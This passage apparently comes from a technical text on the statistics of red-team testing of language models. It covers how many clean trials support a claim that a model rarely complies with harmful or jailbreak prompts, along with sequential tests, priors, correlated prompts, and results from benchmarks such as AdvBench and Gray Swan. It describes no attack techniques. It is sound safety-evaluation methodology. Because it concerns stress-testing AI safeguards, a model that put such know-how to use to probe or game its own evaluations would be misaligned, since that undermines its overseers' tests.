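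The tester must choose the number of allowed failures before starting, because extending a test after seeing a failure makes a bad model more likely to pass. There may also be good reasons to allow none. In the reactor case, the software could have failed once in 6,636 demands and still met the target with 99% confidence, but Littlewood and Wright note that the regulator would not accept software with a known fault, whatever the statistics. A developer might reasonably take the same view of a model that has given real help with a weapon even once.

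Fable 5.1 failed in 5 of 7,124 runs on the newer Gray Swan benchmark. The exact 95% upper limit on the expected number of failures is 10.5, which gives a failure rate of up to 0.15% per run and up to a 14% chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts. This calculation assumes the runs are independent, although many of the attacks share a scenario.

### What a clean run predicts

Developers often want to know the probability that the model will refuse the next N attempts, which a confidence bound does not give. Calculating it requires a *prior*, a probability distribution that reflects how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test. Bayes' theorem then weights each rate by how likely the test results would be at that rate, which gives the *posterior* distribution.

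The simplest prior is uniform, with every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After n clean trials, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that the next N attempts are all clean is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

When N equals n, this probability is about one half, so on this prior a model that has refused 10,000 times in a row has only an even chance of refusing all of the next 10,000 attempts.

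The uniform prior makes almost no difference to upper bounds. Littlewood and Wright prove that it always requires exactly one trial fewer than the classical method, so the reactor test would need 4,602 demands instead of 4,603. Predictions, however, depend on how many demands follow. After 4,602 clean demands, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 46 demands and 18% over the next 1,000. Littlewood and Wright argue that safety requirements should be stated as predictions like these. A regulator who knows only that the failure rate is below 0.1% with 99% confidence can't tell whether the remaining 1% covers rates slightly worse or far worse.

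The two forms of claim also need different numbers of trials. With a uniform prior, a predicted risk of 1% over 100 attempts requires 9,899 clean trials, or about 99 per attempt, while the 95% bound requires 298 per attempt. The prediction needs fewer because it averages over all plausible failure rates, including some that would give a risk well above 1%, whereas the bound requires 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 1%. A report that uses the smaller number should therefore state that its risk figure is an average.

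A failure raises the number of trials needed more when the requirement is a prediction than when it is a bound. In the reactor example, one failure raises the total number of demands from 4,602 to 6,635 if the requirement is a bound, but to 9,229 if it is a prediction for the next 46 demands.

The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, puts more weight than the uniform prior on failure rates close to 0 and 1. With it, the chance that a long clean run is followed by another of the same length is about 71% instead of 50%, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.9/n instead of 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred, and recommends a prior that reflects what the assessor knows. A uniform prior is odd for refusals because it treats a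 90% failure rate as just as plausible as a 1% rate in a model trained to refuse.

### Why testing alone runs out

If a test must include more trials than the use it covers, heavy use soon makes testing impractical. Suppose a model receives a million harmful requests a day. A tester would need about 109 billion clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the risk of even one failure in a year is at most 1%.

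Aviation met this problem decades ago, when a common requirement for critical systems in airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have roughly a 10% chance of such a failure. They also show that an assessor who starts with no prior belief and sees software run for t₀ hours without a failure can give only even odds that it will run for another t₀ hours without one. The assessor would therefore have to watch the software run for 10⁹ hours without a failure before concluding that it will probably meet the requirement.

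A favourable prior does not easily solve this problem. In one of their examples, the assessor wants to conclude, after only 10³ hours of testing, that the software has an even chance of lasting 10⁶ hours. One prior that gives this result already puts the chance at 46% before any testing. The test adds only four percentage points, so the conclusion rests almost entirely on the assessor's initial assumption.

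Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They also reject the common workaround of running several separately written programs and voting on their outputs, because the reliability calculation assumes that the programs fail independently. In an experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

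Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. They calculate that if a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Refusal tests have some of this advantage, because many copies of a model can answer at once and testers don't have to wait for attackers. The limit is then the cost of the trials, which is low for a short answer and much higher for a long agent episode.

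Almost two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message but denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testing can establish depends on the system and the budget. They agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but said that doubts about the test equipment and the grader then matter more than the number of trials. In a refusal test with a target of one failure in a million, if the grader misses half the failures, the true failure rate could be twice the bound the test gives, however many trials the tester runs.

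### Evidence from before the test

Fewer trials are needed if the component under test is allowed to fail more often. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software that shut it down was meant to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The reactor also had a simpler hardware shutdown system. A review of the whole plant found that, with this backup, one software failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, and later testing supported that figure with high confidence. An agent's developer could similarly add a conventional program that blocks forbidden actions. The model could then be allowed a higher failure rate, but only if the program still works on the attempts that get past the model.

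The other way is to count evidence from before the test, such as checks on the design. An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior, and one chosen for mathematical convenience may add unintended optimism. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two beliefs from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this goal". It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

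Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 1% on a system that always fails, so the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as about 1%. Bishop and colleagues found that the method gives very conservative results until the assessor adds a long clean run. Clean trials help because they quickly rule out systems that fail often.

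The effect on the length of a test can be worked out directly. Let g be a goal well below the target rate p₀, and θ the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the model meets it. In the worst case, all the models that meet the goal fail at exactly g, and all the others fail just above p₀. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the model are

θ(1 − g)^n / [(1 − θ)(1 − p₀)^n]

For 95% confidence these odds must reach 19 to 1. When both rates are small, that takes about

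n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p₀ − g)

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to driverless cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

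The same formula applies to the email assistant, with a goal 100 times below the target, or about one failure in a million attempts. Prior confidence of 90% reduces the test from the classical method's 29,808 clean trials to about 7,500, while 10% raises it to about 51,700. At 50% the assessor still needs about 29,600, so the prior belief has to be fairly strong to shorten the test much.

The prior confidence also has to be justified. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest that confidence in a driverless car could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They note that nobody can yet prove a machine-learning system correct in the same way. Strong prior confidence in an agent is therefore easier to defend when it comes from limits on the agent's tools than from the model's training. No amount of clean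 testing will support a bound below g, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in anything better.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to predictions. Under its formula, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the model meets the one-in-a-million goal needs only about 350 clean trials to put the worst-case risk over the next 100 attempts at 1%. Those trials rule out a model that fails often, but the rest of the assurance comes from the prior, so a reader who doubts the 90% has little reason to accept the 1%.

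These calculations still assume independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can instead build doubts about independence into the analysis. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a longer clean run can then eventually reduce conservative confidence. Intuitively, an extremely long run without a failure may mean that the tests resemble each other, as they might if many prompts came from a few templates.

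Prior evidence therefore shortens some tests. *Assessing safety critical systems from operational testing* (2020) concludes that limited prior knowledge can support useful claims about lower reliability targets, but that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

### What existing test sets can establish

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, takes a different approach, asking how far a clean result should change a reader's mind. The analysis compares an unsafe model with failure rate p_u and an acceptable one that fails half as often. After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

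Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_u/2)]^n

The new odds that the model is unsafe equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. If Λ is close to 1, the result provides almost no evidence.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and a safe model fails half as often. The unsafe model is then 0.07 times as likely as the safe one to produce a clean run on all 520 prompts. After seeing a clean run, a reader who had thought the two kinds of model equally likely would put the chance of an unsafe one at about 7%. If the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and the safe one still fails half as often, the ratio is 0.77. The same reader would go only from 50% to 44%, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate would produce a clean run 59% of the time.

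Kaur calculates how many clean trials it takes to reduce the odds by a given factor.

| Unsafe failure rate | Odds fall by 2 | Odds fall by 10 | Odds fall by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The right factor depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the odds that the model is unsafe have to fall by a factor of 100 before it is released.

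Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest change in the odds that one result can produce with a given maximum number of trials. With at most 100,000 trials, a run with no failures cannot halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 attempts. For harms that rare, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

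That threshold depends on choices a reader may not share. The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about cost, and raising it to ten million would lower the threshold a hundredfold. A stricter grader, which counts borderline answers as failures, raises the failure rate and can bring a type of harm back above the threshold. Kaur also accepts that methods that find rare failures more efficiently than independent trials could change the threshold.

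Whether one failure in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than none depends on the unsafe rate. If that rate is 0.1%, one failure raises the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 1.5, while a clean run lowers them by a factor of only 1.3. If it is 1%, one failure lowers the odds by a factor of about 7, because an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times. Both results then favour the acceptable model, the clean run more strongly, although Kaur describes the clean run as outweighing a single failure.

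Kaur also audited eight public test sets, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. None has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%, and the largest is about 14 times too small for the email assistant's target. An 80% chance of detecting that one model fails 0.5% of the time and another 1% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model, more than any of the sets contains. Kaur considered only size, and two of the sets do not measure harmful answers. XSTest's safe prompts check whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

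If an agent refuses all 520 AdvBench prompts, the formula for N attempts supports a claim of at most a 10% risk that it complies at least once in 18 attempts with similar prompts, or at most a 1% risk that it complies in a single attempt.

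## Stopping early, retesting after a fix and testing several behaviours

The formula for a clean run assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. In practice, testers see the results as they come in and may be tempted to keep going until the results look good.

Suppose the target rate is 0.1% and the model fails at exactly that rate, so it should not pass. A tester plans 2,995 trials and requires zero failures, but one occurs. The tester extends the test to about 4,740 trials, where a single failure would still give a 95% upper bound of 0.1%. After a second failure, the tester extends it again to about 6,290. Each of these tests, if chosen at the start, would pass the model only 5% of the time. Allowing one extension after a failure raises the model's chance of passing to 7.6%, and allowing five raises it to about 13%. With no limit on extensions, the model would eventually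 pass at any confidence level.

Ending a test once the model has failed it does not change the test's error rates. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) proves this in the context of vaccines, for a test that ends as soon as the number of side effects exceeds the limit. A clean-run test can therefore end at the first failure, which saves many trials when the model fails often. A model that fails 1% of the time would last about 100 trials on average. A tester can also stop a clean run early and report the weaker bound for the trials completed, provided that any failure would have ended the test.

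A published result must therefore state its stopping rule. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in language-model evaluation, lists the attempt budget and the stopping rule among the minimum details needed to interpret a safety test.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a method that lets the tester check the evidence after every trial. The tester chooses an unacceptable failure rate, here p₀ = 0.1%, and an acceptable one, here pₐ = 0.01%. The tester also sets the chance of passing a model whose failure rate is p₀ and the chance of rejecting one whose failure rate is pₐ, here 5% each.

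The test keeps a running score, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: how probable the results are at 0.1%, divided by how probable they are at 0.01%. Kaur uses the same kind of ratio to judge a finished test. The score starts at zero and changes after each trial:

- A refusal adds ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − pₐ)] = −0.0009005.
- A failure adds ln(p₀/pₐ) = ln 10 = 2.303.

The model passes when the score falls to −ln(0.95/0.05) = −2.944 and fails when it rises to +2.944. The test continues while the score is between those limits.

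With no failures, the model passes after 2.944/0.0009005 trials, or about 3,270. One failure raises the score by 2.303, which is below the upper limit, so a single failure can never end the test. Offsetting it takes 2.303/0.0009005 further refusals, or about 2,557. Two failures add 4.605, which is enough to reject the model if both occur within about the first 1,850 trials.

| Failures so far | Model passes at trial | Model is rejected if the latest failure comes by trial |
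|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,270 | – |
| 1 | 5,830 | – |
| 2 | 8,390 | 1,850 |
| 3 | 10,940 | 4,400 |

The fixed test of 2,995 trials is shorter than even the quickest pass in Wald's test, but it rejects too many acceptable models because it allows no failures. A fairer comparison is with a fixed test that meets both 5% limits, which has to allow two failures.

| Test | Model at 0.1% passes | Model at 0.01% passes | Average trials for a model at 0.01% |
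|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run of 2,995 | 5% | 74% | 2,600 |
| Fixed test of 6,294, up to two failures | 5% | 97% | 6,250 |
| Wald's test | 5.1% | 98% | 4,150 |

Wald's test needs about a third fewer trials on average than the fixed test that allows two failures. Its chance of wrongly passing an agent is 5.1%, slightly over the 5% limit, because the standard boundaries are approximate. Moving the passing score to −ln 20 guarantees a chance of at most 5% but raises the minimum number of trials needed to pass to 3,327.

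Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer trials on average at either of the two named failure rates. The proof does not cover rates in between. If a model fails 0.039% of the time, the score tends neither to rise nor to fall, so the test takes more than 5,000 trials on average and passes the model slightly more than half the time. Even among models that fail at the acceptable rate, about one in 50 needs more than 10,000 trials.

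ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017), an international standard for factory inspection, limits the length of a test by setting a maximum number of items before inspection starts, and it calculates the error rates with that maximum included. It also forbids inspectors to switch types of plan partway through. According to ISO, sequential plans can reduce inspection by up to 85% when quality is very good, but they take much longer than fixed plans when each item is slow to test and many could be tested at once. Long agent episodes fit that description, so a tester can run them in batches and check the score after each batch, although this adds a few unnecessary trials.

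### How much sequential tests save

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply Wald's method to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. When the capability is absent, their sequential test gives the same guarantees as a test with a fixed number of trials, but uses up to 40% fewer trials on average. They also find that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few trials for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. A sequential test would not have helped any evaluation that ended too early to pass even if the model never showed the capability.

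Savings of this size are typical. *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018), which covers general scientific experiments, reports savings of 20% to 30% in tests at the 5% level when there is no effect to find, and more than 50% at the 0.5% level. It also warns that the experimenter must choose the outcome and the test statistic before starting. In a refusal test, the tester must therefore decide beforehand what the grader counts as a failure, because reclassifying a borderline answer late in the test can change the verdict.

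Some larger savings have been reported for easier problems, where tests are short because failures are common. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check whether agents still complete ordinary tasks after a change, and reports 78% fewer trials in experiments with five models. In one worked example, a test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109 to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% rate. The paper says Wald's test needs an average of 52 trials if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%, although the paper's own formula gives about 54 for both.

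### Bounds that hold whenever the tester stops

If nobody fixed a stopping rule, perhaps because testing continued until the budget ran out, a *confidence sequence* still gives a valid bound. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of confidence intervals, one for each sample size, that are all valid together. An ordinary interval is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that this is why an analyst can keep recalculating the interval and use the results to decide when to stop.

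One way to build such a bound is to score the results against an assumed failure rate q. After k failures in n trials, the score is

E = [(1 − q)/(1 − p₀)]^(n−k) · (q/p₀)^k

E starts at 1. If the true failure rate is p₀, the expected value of E stays at 1 however the tester decides when to stop. If q is below p₀, a higher true rate lowers that expected value. E behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best, where the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most one in 20. Statisticians call such a score an *e-process*. *CELEUS* (2026), which uses e-processes to evaluate language models, states the general rule that a tester who waits for the score to reach 1/α before rejecting a hypothesis has at most an α chance of ever rejecting it wrongly. A tester who sees E reach 20 can therefore stop and claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p₀.

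The choice of q determines how well the test tolerates failures. Averaging E over a range of values of q also gives a valid score, so the tester need not guess one value. For a target of 0.1%, the number of trials needed is:

| Assumed rate q | Trials if none fail | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | cannot pass |
| 0.01% | 3,327 | 5,885 |
| Average over 0 to 0.1% | about 4,510 | about 6,850 |
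| Average over 0 to 100% | about 12,420 | about 15,360 |

With q = 0 the method reduces to the ordinary clean run, and with q = 0.01% it matches Wald's test with the stricter passing limit. The method in the last row suits a tester who has not chosen a target, because the same calculation gives an upper bound at every sample size. It requires about four times as many clean trials as a fixed test. The tester still has to choose the method before seeing the results, since picking whichever row gives the best answer would bring back the original problem.

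General-purpose confidence sequences can need far more trials. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly samples answers to a prompt and stops when a confidence sequence puts the rate of false answers clearly above or below a limit. After n samples, the margin around the observed rate is √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)). By that formula, the upper bound would fall to 0.1% only after about 3.4 million trials without a failure. The margin is as wide for a rare failure as for one that happens half the time, so a refusal test with a low target failure rate needs a method designed for rare events.

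### Retesting after a patch or update

When a model fails a test, the developer usually changes something and tests again. The count of clean trials then has to restart, because the earlier trials measured the failure rate of a different system. Keeping the earlier refusals but dropping the failure that prompted the change would be even worse, because it removes only the results that count against the model.

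Old results may provide almost no evidence about a new model. Zhao and colleagues reran 99 recorded agent episodes with the same inputs and random seeds. The original model reproduced all of them, but a new model reproduced none. They also warn that an undeclared change to a tool, the serving software or the model behind a fixed name can make old records unrepresentative. Testers should therefore record the exact version and settings throughout a long test of a commercial model.

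A retest of a patched model should use new prompts as well as new trials. If the developer trained the model to refuse the prompts it had failed on, a run with no failures on those prompts would show only that the training worked on them.

Repeated retesting also gives a bad model more chances to pass. Suppose a model sits exactly at the target rate and five successive patches change nothing. Each retest has a 5% chance of a clean run, so the chance of at least one is

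1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

A developer who reported only the final test would show a clean run at 95% confidence, although the whole procedure had nearly a one-in-four chance of producing a clean run. Dividing the 5% allowance among the planned tests corrects this. With five tests at 1% each, the number of clean trials needed for a 0.1% target rises from 2,995 to 4,603. If the number of patches is unknown, the tester can allow 2.5% for the first test and halve the allowance each time, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first test then needs 3,688 clean trials, and each later test needs about 693 more than the one before.

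When failures are rare, checking that the new version is no worse than the old one takes far more trials than testing the new version directly against the target. By Bhardwaj's formula, a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 25,600 trials of each version.

The developer can reuse some old results when the change is outside the model. Zhao and colleagues studied a gate that refuses risky tool calls and lets the agent try again. They used 7,200 episodes recorded without a gate to predict the harm rate with each of two gates, which would have blocked at least one call in 14% and 41% of the episodes. In those episodes, they restored the saved state at the first blocked call and reran only what followed. The predicted harm rates were 27.9% and 15.8%, compared with 28.8% and 16.5% in live tests. The reruns used 15% of the agent calls needed to test both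 gates live.

An error of 0.7 percentage points is small enough for harm rates of 15% or more, but it is seven times a target rate of 0.1%. The method also assumes that the agent behaves as before until the gate acts. When the researchers told the agent about the gate in its instructions, it abandoned tasks more often than predicted from the old records.

### Several behaviours at once

Developers usually test more than one kind of refusal. If a model is exactly at the target rate for each of 20 behaviours, and the tests are independent with a 5% chance each of passing it, the chance that at least one behaviour wrongly passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians call this the *family-wise error rate*.

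The *Bonferroni correction* keeps it below δ by testing each of m behaviours at δ/m. It works whether or not the tests are independent. The number of clean trials for each behaviour becomes

n ≥ ln(δ/m) / ln(1 − p₀)

| Behaviours | Clean trials for each, p₀ = 0.1% | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 5 | 4,603 | 23,015 |
| 20 | 5,989 | 119,780 |
| 100 | 7,598 | 759,800 |

With 20 behaviours, each needs 5,989 clean trials instead of 2,995. The correction only doubles the number of trials per behaviour because that number grows with the logarithm of m, the number of behaviours. The total number of trials is large mainly because there are 20 behaviours to test.

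A developer who wants to list the behaviours that passed needs the correction, because any of the 20 could be on the list by luck. The correction is unnecessary if the developer will release the model only when all 20 pass. If any behaviour is at or above the target rate, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all 20 pass is also at most 5%. Twenty clean runs of 2,995 trials each therefore support the claim that every rate is below 0.1%.

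Hochberg's procedure covers both cases. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) uses it to decide which of many tests a quantum computer has passed, and notes that it is always at least as powerful as Bonferroni but requires the tests to be independent or positively related. The procedure starts with the weakest result. If that result meets the 5% level, every behaviour passes. If it does not, that behaviour fails, and the next weakest has to meet 2.5% for the rest to pass, then the next 1.67%, and so on. In a test of 20 behaviours, if one has too many failures to pass, each of the other 19 can pass with 3,688 clean trials, compared with 5,989 under Bonferroni.

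The larger difficulty is that good models rarely produce 20 clean runs. A model that fails at a tenth of the target rate on every behaviour has a 55% chance of completing 5,989 trials without a failure, so on average only 11 of the 20 behaviours would pass. Even with runs of 2,995 trials, the chance that all 20 are clean is about 0.25%. Such a model is more likely to pass Wald's test, because an isolated failure only lengthens the test. With the passing limit corrected for 20 behaviours, the test takes 6,654 trials with no failures and about 2,557 more for each failure.

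A statistical correction makes a safety test more cautious only when it makes the test harder for the model to pass. In experiments that look for evidence that a model helps people cause harm, a Bonferroni correction makes harm harder to detect and can hide a real risk, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting both corrected and uncorrected results. It also recommends that researchers who find no significant increase in harm not claim the model is safe until they have tested whether any increase lies within limits set in advance.

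## Dividing trials between different prompts and repeats of one prompt

Even for a single behaviour, a tester can send many prompts once each or a few prompts many times. The two designs support different claims. Suppose models A and B both fail in 1% of trials on average. Model A fails every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Now suppose an attacker picks a prompt at random and keeps sending it.

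| Attempts on the same prompt | Chance of success, model A | Chance of success, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | over 99.99% |

A test that sends 10,000 different prompts once each would find about 100 failures with either model, so it could not distinguish them. Resending the failed prompts would reveal the difference, because all of them would fail again with model A and only about one in 100 with model B. Pooled trials put a bound on the average failure rate, which is 1% for both models, but no useful bound on the worst prompt's failure rate, which is 100% with A and 1% with B.

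Real models can change in this way without the average changing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) measured success rates on 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average single-attempt rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts varied much more as the temperature rose. The paper also warns against comparing one attack's best result in 392 attempts with another's result from a single attempt. It likens this to comparing two-year survival in treated patients with three-year survival in untreated ones.

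### The cost of bounding every prompt

For a claim about the average failure rate across a collection of prompts, the best design uses a new prompt for every trial. If the tester draws each prompt at random from the stated collection and takes one answer, each trial's chance of failure equals the collection's average rate, and the trials are independent however much the prompts differ. The clean-run formula therefore applies unchanged, and 2,995 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the average is below 0.1%.

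A claim about each prompt requires repeated trials of that prompt. The tester can use the Bonferroni correction to give each of 100 prompts its own upper bound of 0.1%, with 95% confidence that all 100 bounds hold. Each prompt then needs about 7,600 clean trials, as with 100 behaviours, or 2,995 if the tester will make a claim only when all 100 prompts pass.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean trials for 0.1% | Clean trials for the email assistant's target |
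|---|---|---|
| The average over a large collection is below the target | 2,995 | 29,808 |
| All of 100 prompts are below it, claimed only if all pass | 299,500 | 2,980,800 |
| Each of 100 prompts has its own bound, all valid together | 759,800 | 7,562,900 |

With a moderate number of repeats per prompt, the upper bound on a single prompt's failure rate can be much higher than the bound on the average across prompts. Suppose a tester sends each of 100 prompts 30 times and sees no failures. The 3,000 trials bound the average failure rate over those 100 prompts at 0.1%, but the 30 trials on any one prompt bound its own rate only at 9.5%. If one prompt failed 9.5% of the time and the others never failed, the average would be 0.095%, which is below the 0.1% bound.

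A tester can combine single trials of many prompts with repeats of some of them. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026), which deals with benchmark scores under a fixed budget, describes running every task once and then repeating a random subset. In a refusal test, the first pass would estimate the average refusal rate, and the repeats would show how consistent the agent's answers to the same prompt are.

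### Correlated answers and the design effect

Repeats are a poor way to estimate an average over a wider collection, because answers to one prompt tend to agree. Suppose the tester draws K prompts at random and takes m answers to each, for n = Km trials in all. Some of the variation in the results comes from differences between prompts (V_between) and some from differences between answers to the same prompt (V_within). The variance of the estimated average is

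(m · V_between + V_within) / n

For a fixed n, this is smallest when m = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the result for a measure of how models' answers differ, and the same algebra holds for failure rates. The result assumes that creating new prompts takes no resources. An agent test may need a hand-built environment for each scenario, in which case some repetition is worthwhile. If a new scenario takes c times the resources of one run, about √(c · V_within/V_between) runs per scenario gives the most precise average. When c = 100 and a tenth of the variance is between scenarios, that is 30 runs.

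The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. It is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. Rewriting the formula with ρ shows that repetition multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where people in the same cluster tend to resemble each other. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average.

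The formula also applies to families of different prompts that share a template or paraphrase one another, with m as the number of prompts per family. In Kaur's example, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 such prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. Adding more prompts to the same families soon adds little, because the effective sample size approaches the number of families divided by ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 families can never be equivalent to more than 1,000 independent trials.

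Measured correlations can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. The correlation for refusals may be different. According to the study, the correction does not apply when comparing models on the same prompts. Sharing prompts makes that comparison more precise, because a hard prompt is hard for every model.

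The correlation also depends on what the tester measures. In an experiment with documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. A tester therefore cannot measure ρ on graded harmfulness scores and assume that the same value applies to rare failures.

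### Why a beta-binomial model is better

The design effect corrects a variance, but a clean-run test depends on the probability of seeing no failures at all. Kaur therefore treats the effective sample size as a rough guide and recommends a *beta-binomial* model. In this model, each prompt or family has its own failure rate p, drawn from a Beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

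p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1)

The mean rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). When a is small, many prompts have rates close to zero.

The two methods can give quite different answers, for example when the target is 0.1%, each family has 25 prompts and the correlation is 0.1. A clean run would need 2,995 prompts if they were all independent. Multiplying by the design effect raises this to about 10,200, more than three times as many. Under the beta-binomial model, a family has a 98.77% chance of producing 25 clean trials when the mean rate is exactly 0.1%, compared with 97.53% for independent prompts. Bringing the chance of an entirely clean run down to 5% takes 243 families, or 6,075 prompts, about twice as many as independent prompts would need.

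The tester has to get the correlation of 0.1 from another source, because a run with no failures has no variation from which to estimate it. Without a defensible figure, it is safest to count each family as a single trial, which would require 2,995 families with no failures.

### Stress testing with repeated prompts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) argues that safety benchmarks cover many prompts but sample each one too few times. Engineers run components under heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. The proposed method adapts this approach by sending the same prompts repeatedly and using sampling temperature as the stress.

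Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark, five in each of 18 risk categories. A benchmark-style run collected three answers per prompt at temperature 0, while the stress test collected 100 per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. A language model graded the answers. Two of the models had nearly equal benchmark scores but very different failure rates at temperature 0.

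| Measure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with 3 answers per prompt (1 is best) | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Harmful answers, 100 per prompt | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful, evasive or incoherent answers, 100 per prompt | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences between models, but extra answers at the same temperature should make an average more precise without changing it much. The benchmark-style score gives one point for a safe answer, half a point for one that does not clearly refuse, and zero for a harmful or incoherent one. Applying this scoring to the 100-answer results gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below the scores from three answers. The gap looks too large for chance, so another difference between the two runs, perhaps in the grading, probably explains much of it.

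Repetition helps to find prompts that fail only occasionally. For all four models, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower with 100 answers than with three. Repetition alone would produce such a drop, but any other difference between the runs may have enlarged it.

Raising the temperature did not reliably make the models fail more often. In a calibration run on Gemma with other prompts, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main test, the failure rates of three of the models barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8, and GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to about 3%.

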